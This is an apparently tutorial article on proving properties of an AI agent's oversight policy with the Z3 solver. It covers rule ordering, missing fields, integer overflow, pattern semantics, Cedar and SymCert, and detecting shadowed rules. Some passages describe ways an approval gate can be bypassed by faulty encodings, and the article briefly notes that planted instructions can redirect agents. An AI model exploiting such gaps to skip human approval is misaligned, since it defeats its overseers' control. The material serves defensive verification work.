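# Checking an AI agent's autonomy policy with an SMT solver: dead rules, escalation monotonicity and the limits of the proof

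## What an autonomy policy is and how a solver proves things about it

An autonomy policy is a set of rules that fixes how much human control each action of an AI agent receives. An agent, in this sense, is a language model connected to tools. It sends email, runs commands, changes bookings or pays invoices, and it does all of this by proposing tool calls, each of which consists of a tool's name and some arguments. For every proposed call the policy returns an oversight level. Four levels make a workable scale. At level 0 the action runs at once; at level 1 it runs and leaves a log entry for later review; at level 2 it waits until one person approves it; at level 3 it waits for two people. Many products also have an outcome that blocks the action outright. A single rule can be as short as this:

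> If the action is a refund and the amount is above 500 euros, the oversight level is 2.

The condition in the first half is the rule's guard. One guard is easy to read, but eighty are hard to check together when several people wrote them over two years and many of them match the same actions. *Automated Policy Analysis* (Arkoudas, Loeb and colleagues, 2012) describes manual inspection of such rule sets as tedious and error-prone, and uses an SMT solver instead. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. The values can be numbers, text or other kinds of data. Once someone has translated a policy into formulas, the solver can prove a claim about every input the policy could receive, or return an input for which the claim fails.

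### Why the rules sit outside the model

Many deployments put the rules in the model's own instructions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well this works by giving a 26-billion-parameter model an airline's written policy and letting it serve simulated customers. The model made 353 calls that changed something, such as a booking, and 66.3% of them broke the policy (36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation). With a rule-checking gate between the model and its tools, only 3 of 116 such calls broke it. The model is small by 2026 standards, and a stronger one would presumably break fewer rules, but a lower rate would still not guarantee that every call follows the policy.

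*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that tool calls are the natural place to enforce a policy. A language model can decide differently when someone words the same request differently, and an attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A requirement such as "send data only to authorised recipients" has to hold however the model reasons. Every external effect of the agent passes through its tool calls, and unlike the model's reasoning, they have a fixed structure that a program can inspect.

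The enforcement point is the software that intercepts the agent's calls and applies the policy. In Claude Code, a coding agent, it is the program surrounding the model. Anthropic states in its documentation that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and tools that lets a security team change the rules without touching the agent's code. Keeping the policy separate from the agent also makes proof possible, because a list of rules is already nearly a formula, whereas nobody can write down a large model's behaviour as a formula of manageable size. AWS makes this a design requirement, stating that policies can work at scale only if people find them easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

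### When two rules match the same action

Guards overlap, so every policy needs a method for combining the rules that match one action. Under first-match evaluation, the enforcement point tries the rules in a fixed order and applies the first one whose guard holds. The order can follow the text or a priority number on each rule, as in Google's *Policy engine*, the documentation for the Gemini command-line agent. OpenCode's *Permissions* describes a policy in which the last matching rule wins, so exceptions come after the general rule.

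Other systems ignore order and let denial override permission. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe this method for Amazon's cloud permissions in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and no statement denies it, so a request that no statement mentions is denied. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write agent policies, works the same way. A policy with more than two outcomes can apply the strictest outcome among all matching rules. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for the coding agent Codex, ranks "forbidden" above "prompt" and "prompt" above "allow".

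The choice changes what a policy does even when its text stays the same. Take two rules for a coding agent that uses git, the version-control program:

1. Any git command runs at once.
2. The command `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, waits for a person's confirmation.

A push matches both rules. The table shows the result under each method, and the last column shows the result if the second rule is changed to forbid pushes altogether.

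| How the rules combine | Rule 2 requires confirmation | Rule 2 forbids pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First match, in the order above | runs at once | runs at once |
| Last match, in the order above | waits for a person | does not run |
| Denial overrides permission, permission overrides confirmation | runs at once | does not run |
| Strictest match | waits for a person | does not run |

Two current products differ in this respect. Claude Code and Docker's agent both sort their rules into three lists, named deny, ask and allow. Claude Code checks them in the order deny, ask, allow, so the push waits for the user. Because that order runs from strictest to most lenient, the first match is always the strictest. The order in Docker's *Permissions* is deny, allow, ask. There the broad permission for git commands matches before the enforcement point checks the ask list, and the push runs without confirmation.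 Someone who moved a set of rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent would lose a safeguard without changing a rule. A proof about a policy therefore applies to the rules together with one combining method, and it no longer holds if the method changes.

### Satisfiability modulo theories

SMT is short for "satisfiability modulo theories". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. In the simplest case, every variable is either true or false. For example, "*p* or *q*, and not *p*" is satisfiable, with *p* false and *q* true, but "*p* and not *p*" is unsatisfiable.

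Policies refer to amounts, file paths and tool names, which are hard to describe using only true and false. A theory defines the values of a data type and how symbols such as "<", "+" or "begins with" behave on them. The most important theories for policies cover whole numbers, strings (pieces of text) and enumerated types, whose values come from a short fixed list such as *read*, *write* and *delete*. The choice of theory can change the answer. For example, the constraints *x* > 3 and *x* < 4 have no solution if *x* must be a whole number, but many if *x* can be a fraction.

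To describe an agent's action, one declares a variable for each field of the tool call and then states constraints on the variables. One formula can mix theories:

```
action = delete
path begins with "/backup/"
file_count > 100
```

A solver would find these three lines satisfiable together and return values that fit them, such as a deletion of 101 files under `/backup/old`. *Emergent Formal Verification*, a March 2026 paper, applies the idea directly to tools. It represents each tool parameter as a typed variable in Z3, a widely used solver, and checks whether any combination of parameters can contain forbidden text such as `DROP TABLE`, the database command that deletes a table.

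A solver can return "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or its methods can't settle the formula. Text patterns are a common cause. Backes and colleagues found that neither Z3 nor a second solver, CVC4, could determine whether any string matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where the star stands for any run of characters. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern only adds a requirement to the second. They also found that a small change in how they wrote a formula could turn a quick problem into one that never finished. An "unknown" result therefore gives no information about the policy, and counting it as a pass proves nothing.

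### Proof by searching for a violation

A property of a policy is normally a claim about all inputs, for example that every refund above 500 euros waits for approval. A solver checks whether at least one input satisfies a formula. To prove a property, one therefore gives the solver the property's negation, a formula that describes a violation. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no violation exists and the property holds. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns values that form a counterexample, a concrete action on which the policy violates the property.

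A small case shows the mechanism. Network connections go to numbered ports from 0 to 65535, and the ports from 0 to 1023 belong to standard services such as remote login and mail. Suppose an organisation wants one person to approve every connection that its agent opens to a port in that lower range, and the author of the policy writes the guard as `port < 1023`. The property is that the guard holds for every port up to and including 1023. A violation is a port that satisfies three constraints at once:

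```
0 ≤ port ≤ 65535        the port exists
port ≤ 1023             the organisation wants approval for it
not (port < 1023)       the guard misses it
```

The third line means port ≥ 1023. Combined with the second line, it leaves 1023 as the only possible value, so the solver returns port = 1023. The author corrects the guard to `port < 1024` and runs the check again. No whole number is both at most 1023 and at least 1024, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the guard covers the whole range.

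Counterexamples are more instructive when the fault is harder to see. Backes and colleagues describe a university course's storage folder that contains an exam and an answer sheet. The intended policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the folder and then denies students the answer sheet. The second policy permits a request that the intended policy refuses. Because the denial names only students, someone with no connection to the university can read the answer sheet. This gap is easy to miss because the denial seems to protect the answers.

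The search formula needs care, because a solver returns any violation that fits, however unhelpful. *MANTRA* (2026), a work on benchmarks for agents that use tools, compares two formal descriptions of how an agent should behave. The obvious query, for behaviour that meets one description but not the other, was too coarse because Z3 could satisfy it in spurious ways that did not isolate the real disagreement. Finding a sequence of tool calls that showed the conflict required a more specific query.

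A test runs the policy on one concrete action and compares the result with the expected one. Codex lets a rule's author attach sample commands that should match and others that should not, and it checks them when it loads the file. One sample in OpenAI's documentation shows that a rule for `gh pr view` does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which has an option in the middle, but someone had to think of that case first. In the port example, a hundred ports picked at random would include 1023 about once in 650 attempts. An experienced tester would try the edges of the range and find the fault in a minute, and a script could check all 65,536 ports. Neither approach works well once an action has several fields. A port and a 32-bit IPv4 address together have some 281 trillion combinations, which would take almost nine years to check at a million a second. The solver works on the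 inequalities themselves instead of listing combinations, so the port proof would be no harder with a billion ports. Tests still have one advantage, which is that they run the real enforcement software, while the solver works on a translation of the rules.

### Sound and complete checks

A check is sound if it misses no violations, so when it reports that a property holds, the property does hold. It is complete if it raises no false alarms, so every violation it reports is one the policy permits.

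Backes and colleagues give a pair of policies that shows how a simpler tool can both raise false alarms and miss real holes. Each policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the message comes from one named source, but the second uses a variant of the condition that also holds when the request names no source. The first policy is therefore safe, while the second lets anyone send messages by leaving the source out. A tool that scans the text for "anyone" and reports every hit raises a false alarm on the first policy. Changing the tool to pass any policy with a condition on the source makes it miss the hole in the second. The logical translation distinguishes the two policies because it captures what the condition means when the source is missing.

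Solver-based checks can be unsound too, usually because someone limited the search. Hughes and Bultan (2008) translated access policies into true-or-false formulas and examined them only up to a fixed size. Backes and colleagues call this unsound because a violation may lie beyond the bound. One can either extend the search or claim less. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) claims less, with a theorem that an unsatisfiable result rules out violations in sessions up to a given length but not in longer ones. A check can also be unsound if the translation ignores a feature of the policy language. *Emergent Formal Verification* handles this in its checker for program code by flagging loops and text operations as unsupported. Staying sound in this way leaves some questions unanswered. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, defend this tradeoff, arguing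 that a sound system may decline to answer where it would otherwise have to guess.

### From firewalls to agents

The technique is about twenty years old and comes from the analysis of access-control and firewall rules. In 2005, Fisler and colleagues published methods for verifying access policies and finding what a change to them would affect. Arkoudas and colleagues moved such questions to SMT solvers in 2012, which let them handle policies that include arithmetic. In 2014, Microsoft Research described SecGuru, a tool that compares network rules with a solver. Amazon's Zelkova, the system behind the paper by Backes and colleagues, followed in 2018 for cloud permissions. Applications to agents' tool calls date from 2025. Shi and colleagues first posted *Progent* that April, and its current version uses Z3 to decide whether a proposed change to an agent's policy would permit any new tool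 call. AWS released its agent policies for general use in March 2026, with automated checks for rules that permit everything or nothing. Yu and colleagues doubt that a solver is always necessary. In two policies that a language model had turned into rules, they could find every type of structural defect they observed by comparing the rules with the tools' definitions. These defects included a rule that reads an argument its tool does not have and one that blocks the login step it requires. Checking a claim about how a policy treats one action compared with another, across all amounts and destinations, needs a different kind of search.

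## Translating the policy into formulas

A mistake in translating a policy into formulas turns every later proof into a proof about a different policy. The example from here on is the autonomy policy of a customer-service agent in an online shop. The agent can read records, pay refunds and delete data. Its policy uses first-match evaluation:

| Rule | Guard | Oversight level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the action only reads data | 0 (runs at once) |
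| 2 | refund of at most $100 | 0 |
| 3 | refund of at most $1,000 | 1 (runs, with a log entry for review) |
| 4 | refund of at most $5,000 to a VIP customer | 0 |
| 5 | refund of more than $1,000 | 2 (one person approves) |
| 6 | refund of $500 to $2,000 on a flagged account | 2 |
| 7 | refund of more than $10,000 | 3 (two people approve) |
| 8 | reversible deletion | 1 |
| 9 | irreversible deletion | 2 |
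| Default | anything else | 2 |

A flagged account is one the shop suspects of fraud. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but the list has several faults of the kind that build up as people add rules.

### Variables and guards

Each field that appears in a guard becomes a variable with a type. The action comes from a short list of tools, so it gets an enumerated type. The amount is a whole number of dollars, and the other three fields are true or false. In Z3's Python interface the declarations and guards look like this:

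```python
from z3 import *

Action, (read, refund, delete, other) = EnumSort(
    "Action", ["read", "refund", "delete", "other"])
action = Const("action", Action)
amount = Int("amount")
vip, flagged, reversible = Bools("vip flagged reversible")

rules = [                       # (guard, oversight level)
    (action == read, 0),
    (And(action == refund, amount <= 100), 0),
    (And(action == refund, amount <= 1000), 1),
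    (And(action == refund, vip, amount <= 5000), 0),
    (And(action == refund, amount > 1000), 2),
    (And(action == refund, flagged, amount >= 500, amount <= 2000), 2),
    (And(action == refund, amount > 10000), 3),
    (And(action == delete, reversible), 1),
    (And(action == delete, Not(reversible)), 2),
]
default = 2
```

Here `amount` has no value yet, so Python turns `amount <= 100` into part of a formula for the solver to use later, rather than working out whether it is true. The fourth action, `other`, stands for every tool that the rules don't name.

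Even these few lines contain decisions that no solver can check, such as the unit of `amount`. The formula `amount <= 100` looks the same in dollars and cents, but if the payment tool uses cents, the formula covers refunds only up to one dollar, and every threshold in the policy is wrong by a factor of 100.

### Firing conditions

Under first-match evaluation, a rule decides only those matching actions that no earlier rule has taken. Its firing condition is therefore its guard together with the negation of every earlier guard. With *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on for the guards, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the firing condition of rule *i* is

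> *F*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ ∧ ¬*g*₁ ∧ ¬*g*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*g*ᵢ₋₁

Rule 3 matches every refund up to $1,000, but rule 2 already decides those up to $100, so rule 3 decides refunds from $101 to $1,000. Because rules 2 and 3 together decide every refund up to $1,000, rule 4 decides only VIP refunds from $1,001 to $5,000. Rule 5's firing condition contains the negation of rule 4's condition, "VIP and at most $5,000", or equivalently "not VIP, or more than $5,000". Rule 5 therefore decides refunds above $1,000 to ordinary customers and refunds above $5,000 to VIPs.

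By rule 9 there are eight negations to combine, and doing this by hand invites mistakes. The code is short:

```python
guards = [guard for guard, _ in rules]
fires = [And([g] + [Not(earlier) for earlier in guards[:i]])
         for i, g in enumerate(guards)]
fires_default = Not(Or(guards))
```

For any input, exactly one of these ten conditions holds, because either some guard is the first to hold or no guard holds. An easy way to test the code is to ask the solver for an input on which two of the conditions hold, or none of the conditions hold.

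### The oversight level as one expression

Many properties concern the level an action receives, not the rule that assigned it. For those, it helps to write the whole policy as a single if-then-else expression: if *g*₁ then 0, else if *g*₂ then 0, else if *g*₃ then 1, and so on down to the default.

```python
def first_match(rules, default):
    level = IntVal(default)
    for guard, value in reversed(rules):
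        level = If(guard, IntVal(value), level)
    return level

level = first_match(rules, default)
```

The loop builds the chain from the inside out, starting with the default, then wrapping rule 9 around it, then rule 8, and so on up to rule 1, whose guard comes first. Without `reversed`, rule 9 would be outermost and the expression would describe a policy in which the last matching rule wins, but Z3 would not report an error.

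### Domain assumptions

At this point the solver may choose any whole number as the amount. It can return a refund of −$50, which rule 2 lets through at level 0. If no such refund can exist, the counterexample is useless, and the remedy is to state what the possible inputs look like:

```python
domain = amount >= 0
solve(domain, action == refund, vip, amount == 3000, level != 0)
```

The function `solve` searches for values that satisfy all its arguments. Here it prints "no solution", which proves that a $3,000 refund to a VIP runs at once, whatever the other fields contain.

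Every domain assumption removes inputs from the search, so other software must enforce it. Assuming that amounts are not negative is safe if the payment tool rejects negative amounts. If the tool accepts them and charges the customer instead, the proof leaves out an action the agent can actually take. Assumptions can also accidentally contradict one another, which leaves the search space empty and makes every property come out as proved. Running `solve(domain)` on its own catches this, since the domain should always have a solution.

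### Encoding other ways of combining rules

If the strictest matching rule should win, the same function still works. One sorts the rules from the highest level to the lowest, and the first match is then the strictest:

```python
strictest = first_match(
    sorted(rules, key=lambda rule: rule[1], reverse=True), default)
solve(domain, level != strictest)
```

The last line makes the solver look for an action that the two methods treat differently, and many exist. A VIP refund of $3,000 matches rules 4 and 5, so it moves from level 0 to level 2. A $60 refund to anyone matches rules 2 and 3, so it moves from level 0 to level 1. Rule 3 was written as "at most $1,000" on the assumption that rule 2 would take the small refunds first, so rule 2 has no effect without the order.

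When denial overrides permission, the formula no longer depends on any order. With one list of guards that permit an action and another list of guards that forbid it, an action may run if

```python
allowed = And(Or(permits), Not(Or(forbids)))
```

An action that matches no rule fails the first half of the formula, so it is denied by default without a separate rule. To add a few absolute prohibitions to a policy with oversight levels, one can treat "blocked" as level 4 and write `If(Or(forbids), 4, level)`.

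### Missing fields

Every variable in Z3 has a value, but a real tool call may lack a field. Engines, the part of the enforcement point that evaluates the rules, differ in how they handle a missing field. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated 16 May, describes one such engine in detail. Each rule has a priority and exactly one condition, which consists of a field, an operator and a value. The engine tries the rules from highest priority to lowest, and the first match determines whether it allows the call, allows and logs it, or denies it. If no rule matches, the engine allows the call unless the policy's author has set a different default.

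The worked policy does not fit this syntax, because its refund rules need at least two conditions each and the rules of Agent OS have no outcome in which a person approves the action. The draft's treatment of missing fields carries over easily, though. A condition on a field that doesn't exist is false and must not cause an error. If the agent proposes a refund without an amount, rules 2 to 7 don't match, because they all depend on the amount. Rules 1, 8 and 9 concern other actions, so the refund reaches the default, which in the worked policy requires one person's approval. Under the default in Microsoft's draft, the refund would run at once. If the payment tool treats a missing amount as "refund the whole order", even the largest refunds could then go out without approval.

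The first encoding cannot represent this case. In it every refund is either at most $1,000 or more than $1,000, so rules 3 and 5 between them seem to leave nothing for the default. The repair is a further variable that records whether the field is present:

```python
has_amount, has_reversible = Bools("has_amount has_reversible")
pay  = And(action == refund, has_amount)
wipe = And(action == delete, has_reversible)

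rules[1] = (And(pay, amount <= 100), 0)     # rule 2; rules 3 to 7 likewise
rules[7] = (And(wipe, reversible), 1)       # rule 8
rules[8] = (And(wipe, Not(reversible)), 2)  # rule 9
```

After changing the remaining refund rules in the same way and rebuilding `guards` and `level`, one can ask whether any rule matches a refund without an amount:

```python
solve(action == refund, Not(has_amount), Or(guards))    # no solution
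```

Deletions also need an extra variable to record whether the reversibility field is present, because a deletion without that field matches neither rule 8 nor rule 9. The VIP and flagged fields don't need one, because the guards only ever require them to be true, so a missing field has the same effect as a false one. An account without fraud data therefore counts as not flagged, which may not be what the shop wants.

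Translation errors usually involve negation. In Agent OS, `ne` means "not equal", and a condition such as `agent_id ne "admin"` is false if the call has no `agent_id`. If the translator writes this condition as the negation of "`agent_id` equals admin", the formula is true when `agent_id` is missing. Each individual condition therefore has to include a check that the field is present, before any negation is applied.

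The translation must also account for which fields the engine actually receives, which the policy file does not show. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* includes a strict policy for production and a relaxed one for development. Their rules check the tool's name, the number of tokens (units of text), the number of tool calls and a confidence score. The tutorial also describes a component that calls the engine for each incoming message and passes it the agent, the message, a timestamp, a streaming setting and a message count. If it passes nothing else, no rule in either file can match. The strict policy denies by default, so it would block every message. The development policy allows by default, and its two limits would never apply.

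### Errors and overflow

A condition can also fail because a field has the wrong type, for example when a model writes the amount as the text "5000". Microsoft's draft lets each implementation decide the result of comparing text with a number, as long as it doesn't crash. An implementation that returns "false" treats the amount as missing. If the engine hits an unexpected exception, it must deny the action. Two similar defects in a tool call can therefore lead to opposite outcomes.

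Policy engines differ in how they handle faulty conditions and priorities. SecureAuth's *Access Policies* describes a first-match gateway that denies any request that no rule matches and errs toward refusal when a condition is faulty. In AI Agent Assembly's *Policy YAML Reference*, an approval condition that the engine cannot evaluate counts as true, so the action waits for a person. The engine in agent-policy's *Policy Language Reference* also takes the first match but sorts priorities in ascending order, so a rule with priority 10 beats one with priority 20, whereas it would lose in Agent OS.

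Arithmetic causes a less visible problem. Z3's `Int` has no upper limit, but many programming languages store whole numbers in 32 or 64 bits. In a signed 32-bit type, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 can produce −2,147,483,648. The worked policy only compares amounts with constants and is safe from this. Suppose, however, that rule 2 tested the refund plus a fee:

```python
a, f = Ints("a f")
solve(a > 1000, f >= 0, a + f <= 100)      # no solution

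a, f = BitVecs("a f", 32)
solve(a > 1000, f >= 0, a + f <= 100)      # finds values
```

In the second version, the sum wraps around to a negative number, which is below 100, so a refund of about two billion dollars runs immediately. The right encoding depends on the language the engine is written in. Integers overflow in Rust and Go but not in Python, and Microsoft intends its specification for all three, along with TypeScript and .NET.

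### Patterns and unknown tools

Regular expressions, the patterns that many policies use for commands and tool names, have two common meanings. A full match requires the pattern to describe the whole text. A search succeeds if the pattern fits any part of it. Z3's `InRe` performs a full match, while Agent OS searches for its blocked patterns and ignores upper and lower case. To express a search in Z3, one allows any text on both sides:

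```python
name = String("name")
anything = Full(ReSort(StringSort()))
full_match = InRe(name, Re("read"))
search = InRe(name, Concat(anything, Re("read"), anything))
```

Encoding a pattern search as a full match can hide a real hole or cause a false alarm, depending on the rule. If a rule lets tools with names matching `read` run immediately, an engine that searches for the pattern also lets `read_and_delete` run. The formula covers only a tool named exactly `read`, so the solver misses the hole. If the rule instead blocks tools with names matching `delete`, the solver reports that `bulk_delete` gets past the rule, even though the engine blocks it.

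An enumerated type carries a similar risk. If it lists only `read`, `refund` and `delete`, the solver doesn't check tools that the shop connects later, or calls in which the model writes `Refund` with a capital letter. Adding a single value, `other`, covers those cases as long as every guard treats all unlisted names alike. A guard that uses a pattern can treat unlisted names differently, so the tool's name then has to be a string.

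### Comparing the formula with the running engine

Even a careful reading of the documentation leaves some questions open. In Agent OS, a company can set a policy at the root of a directory tree and let subfolders add their own rules. In an example from Microsoft's draft documentation, a root rule named `no-delete` denies deletion with priority 200. A subfolder has a rule of the same name that allows deletion with priority 300, and the engine discards the subfolder's rule. If that rule had a new name, the merge procedure would add it to the list, where it would come first because of its higher priority and permit the deletion. However, a later part of the draft requires a denial from any source to block the action. No formula can satisfy both passages, so someone has to check what the software does. The draft also doesn't specify which of two rules with equal priority comes first, though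 every rule without a stated priority gets the value 0.

Microsoft has announced that the next version of the toolkit will use a different policy layer, which Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes as a public preview. Teams write its rules in Cedar or in Rego, another policy language. The layer denies an action if a runtime error occurs, and one of its verdicts sends an action to a person for approval. After the change, Cedar or Rego would determine what a missing field means, so a translation made for the May draft would need revision.

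The easiest way to test a translation is to replay each of the solver's counterexamples as a real tool call in a test environment and compare the engine's oversight level with the one given by the formula. If they differ, the translation is wrong. But a proof produces no counterexample, so replay can't reveal that a formula wrongly excludes a violation. One can reduce this gap by having the solver generate an example of each satisfiable firing condition and replaying those too.

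A broader test runs the formula and the engine on the same inputs, without waiting for the solver to choose them. Z3 can evaluate the formula on a concrete call:

```python
names = {"read": read, "refund": refund, "delete": delete}

def formula_level(call):
    result = substitute(level,
        (action, names.get(call["tool"], other)),
        (has_amount, BoolVal("amount" in call)),
        (amount, IntVal(call.get("amount", 0))),
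        (vip, BoolVal(call.get("vip", False))),
        (flagged, BoolVal(call.get("flagged", False))),
        (has_reversible, BoolVal("reversible" in call)),
        (reversible, BoolVal(call.get("reversible", False))))
    return simplify(result).as_long()
```

As with the port numbers, randomly drawn amounts would rarely hit a boundary, so the test should include each threshold in the policy and the numbers on either side of it. The worked policy has six thresholds, which give 18 amounts. Adding zero and a missing amount makes 20, and testing each with the four combinations of VIP and flagged makes 80 refunds. Three kinds of deletion, one read and one unknown tool bring the total to 85 calls. The test should also include random calls, some with text where a number belongs, because the fixed list contains only the cases its author thought of.

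*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of this method on Amazon's policy language. The developers generate random policies, data and requests, run them through both the production code and a formal model of the language, and compare the results. This has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs since the project began.

### Why Cedar has an exact translation

Testing can still miss an error. The remaining option is to prove the translator correct for every policy the language allows, which is feasible only if the language is simple enough.

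Cedar policies consist of permit and forbid statements, and a forbid statement overrides any permit statement. Each decision is either allow or deny, so a policy with four oversight levels would need several Cedar decisions, such as "may this run without approval?" and "is one approval enough?". Statements refer to users, resources and groups, and a schema declares the fields of each.

Cutler and colleagues restricted Cedar so that a solver could handle all of it. The language has no general loops, allows whole numbers to be added and subtracted but multiplied only by constants, and matches text with a simple wildcard instead of full regular expressions. The schema fixes the type of every field, so every expression has a matching type in the solver. Cedar's validator rejects any statement that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. A refund rule would have to include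 `context has amount && context.amount <= 100`, which prompts whoever writes it to consider what happens without an amount.

Some errors remain possible. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, and a sum that doesn't fit causes an error instead of wrapping around. A statement that ends in an error doesn't take effect, so if a forbid statement fails this way, a broad permit statement could let the request through. The translation reproduces this behavior exactly by giving every expression either a value or a special result, "none", for an error. A statement takes effect only if its result is "true". Cedar's verification library also includes a query that checks whether a statement can ever end in an error.

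Groups were harder to translate. Teams can belong to other teams, but no team may belong to itself through a chain of memberships. Without this rule, a solver might raise a false alarm by returning a request in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Stating the rule for all teams takes a formula that begins "for every team", and such formulas can make a solver time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy can look up only a limited set of users, resources and groups. Stating the rule for that set is enough, and it keeps the formula in a class that a solver can always decide in principle. The resulting encoding misses no violations and raises no false alarms.

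### SymCert's proof of the translator

In 2024, part of this argument existed only as a proof on paper. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, completed it in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. The central theorem is that, for every Cedar expression and every request, evaluating the expression with Cedar's own rules gives the same result as translating it into a formula and evaluating that formula on the same values, including when the result is an error.

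An earlier attempt in Dafny, another verification language, tackled the theorem in one piece. It grew to about 8,000 lines for only a subset of Cedar and was fragile and hard to maintain. Torlak split the theorem into two simpler properties. The first is that when a concrete value such as 60 replaces the variable in `amount <= 100`, the translator produces the same answer as Cedar, "true". The second is that translating the expression and then inserting 60 gives the same result as inserting 60 and then translating. Together they give the theorem, since evaluating the formula on 60 equals translating with 60 inserted, which equals Cedar's answer. This final step takes four lines of Lean.

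Proving that there are no false alarms took further work. A solver describes group membership with functions that cover every possible group, including ones not in the policy, and it may create impossible membership cycles among those. SymCert keeps the solver's answer for the groups that matter, removes all memberships from the rest and cuts the result down to a finite request. Torlak proved that the repaired counterexample still violates the property. The proofs also exposed subtle bugs in the translator, mainly in the error handling and the code that simplifies formulas.

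| Part of SymCert | Lines of model | Hours on model | Lines of proof | Hours on proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator and its supporting definitions | 1,377 | 81 | 16,538 | 327 |
| Permit and forbid logic | 16 | 1 | 411 | 11 |
| Group constraints and counterexamples | 280 | 29 | 4,798 | 167 |
| Connection to the solver | 566 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,239 | 158 | 21,747 | 505 |

The 663-hour total is about four months of full-time work for one person. Later additions took much less time. Torlak wrote five analyses, such as whether two policy sets allow the same requests, in less than an hour and proved them correct in seven hours. Three new features of the Cedar language later required changes to SymCert. The first took a few minutes, support for tags took four days, and support for dates and times took eight days for a developer who was new to Lean.

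The last row before the total has no proof. SymCert assumes that the solver and the code that communicates with it are correct. The production version is a separate program in Rust, so the proof does not cover it directly. AWS compares it with the Lean version every day by random testing. The theorems in Cedar's library also assume that the data supplied with a request includes every user, resource and group that the request or the policy refers to. Torlak explains that without this assumption, almost any interesting property would fail on incomplete data. The guarantee does not cover software that calls Cedar with some of this data missing.

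Months of proof work can be worthwhile for a language that many organisations share. A company with nine rules in its own format would do better to adopt such a language, or to write the short encoding above and compare it with the engine whenever either changes.

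## Finding rules that can never take effect

Once a policy is written as formulas, a solver can look for some faults in it even if no one has stated what the policy should achieve. One such fault is a dead rule, which decides no possible action. Rule 7 of the shop's policy requires two people to approve refunds above $10,000, but it is dead because rule 5 comes first and matches every refund above $1,000. A $50,000 refund therefore goes out after one approval. Someone reading the policy file would see the stricter rule and have little reason to suspect that it has no effect.

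A rule is dead if its guard contradicts itself or if earlier rules shadow it. Two other faults are easy to confuse with these: a redundant rule, whose removal would change no outcome, and a pair of rules that match the same action but assign it different levels. Each has its own query:

| Fault | What the solver finds | Error or intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory guard | no input satisfies the guard | almost always an error |
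| Shadowed rule | some input satisfies the guard, but none satisfies the firing condition | an error if the matching actions get a different level from the one in the rule |
| Redundant rule | no action's level changes when the rule goes | often intended |
| Overlap with different outcomes | an action that one rule decides also matches a later rule with another level | usually intended under first-match evaluation |

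The three queries about single rules fit in one loop. It uses `guards`, `fires` and `level` from the encoding that records missing fields:

```python
def possible(*constraints):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(domain, *constraints)
    answer = s.check()
    if answer == unknown:
        raise RuntimeError("the solver could not decide")
    return answer == sat

for i, guard in enumerate(guards):
    without = first_match(rules[:i] + rules[i+1:], default)
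    if not possible(guard):
        print("rule", i + 1, "contradicts itself")
    elif not possible(fires[i]):
        print("rule", i + 1, "is shadowed")
    elif not possible(level != without):
        print("rule", i + 1, "is redundant")
```

For the worked policy, the program prints that rules 6 and 7 are shadowed and rule 9 is redundant. The program has to stop if the solver returns "unknown" during this check, because if it treated that result as "impossible", it could report a live rule as dead, and someone might then delete the rule.

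### Guards that contradict themselves

The worked policy has no contradictory guards, but they are easy to write, often because of the word "and". A manager who says that refunds and deletions need two approvals means that an action of either kind needs two. Someone who translates this into the guard `And(action == refund, action == delete)` gets a rule that never matches, because no action is both a refund and a deletion. The correct guard is `Or(action == refund, action == delete)`.

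Some guards are contradictory only because of a domain assumption. For example, the domain excludes negative amounts, so the loop would report that a rule escalating negative refunds to a person contradicts itself, even if the payment tool accepts such refunds and the rule is a real safeguard. Before anyone deletes such a rule, it is worth rerunning the query without `domain` to check whether the guard contradicts itself or only the domain assumption.

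### Shadowed rules and unsatisfiable cores

Rule 6 requires a person's approval for refunds of $500 to $2,000 on flagged accounts. It never takes effect, because rule 3 already matches the part of that range up to $1,000 and rule 5 matches the rest. As a result, a $700 refund on an account the shop suspects of fraud runs with only a log entry. A tool that compares rules two at a time would report that neither rule shadows rule 6, since rule 3 doesn't match a $1,500 refund and rule 5 doesn't match a $700 one. The solver detects that the two rules together cover rule 6, because the firing condition negates all the earlier guards at once.

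Knowing that a rule is dead doesn't tell its author why. In a list of eighty rules the cause could be any of the earlier ones, or several together. An unsatisfiable core narrows this down. It is a subset of the constraints that already has no solution by itself. If each earlier guard's negation carries a label, the labels in the core name the rules responsible:

```python
set_param("smt.core.minimize", True)

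def blockers(i):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(domain, guards[i])
    for j in range(i):
        s.assert_and_track(Not(guards[j]), f"rule {j + 1}")
    return s.unsat_core() if s.check() == unsat else None

blockers(6)     # rule 7: the core contains rule 5
blockers(5)     # rule 6: the core contains rules 3 and 5
```

The first line makes Z3 return a minimal core, meaning that removing any constraint makes the rest satisfiable. Without that line, the core may include irrelevant rules. There may also be more than one minimal core. If two earlier rules each cover the dead rule completely, the core includes only one of them, and moving that one after the dead rule leaves it dead because the other still covers it.

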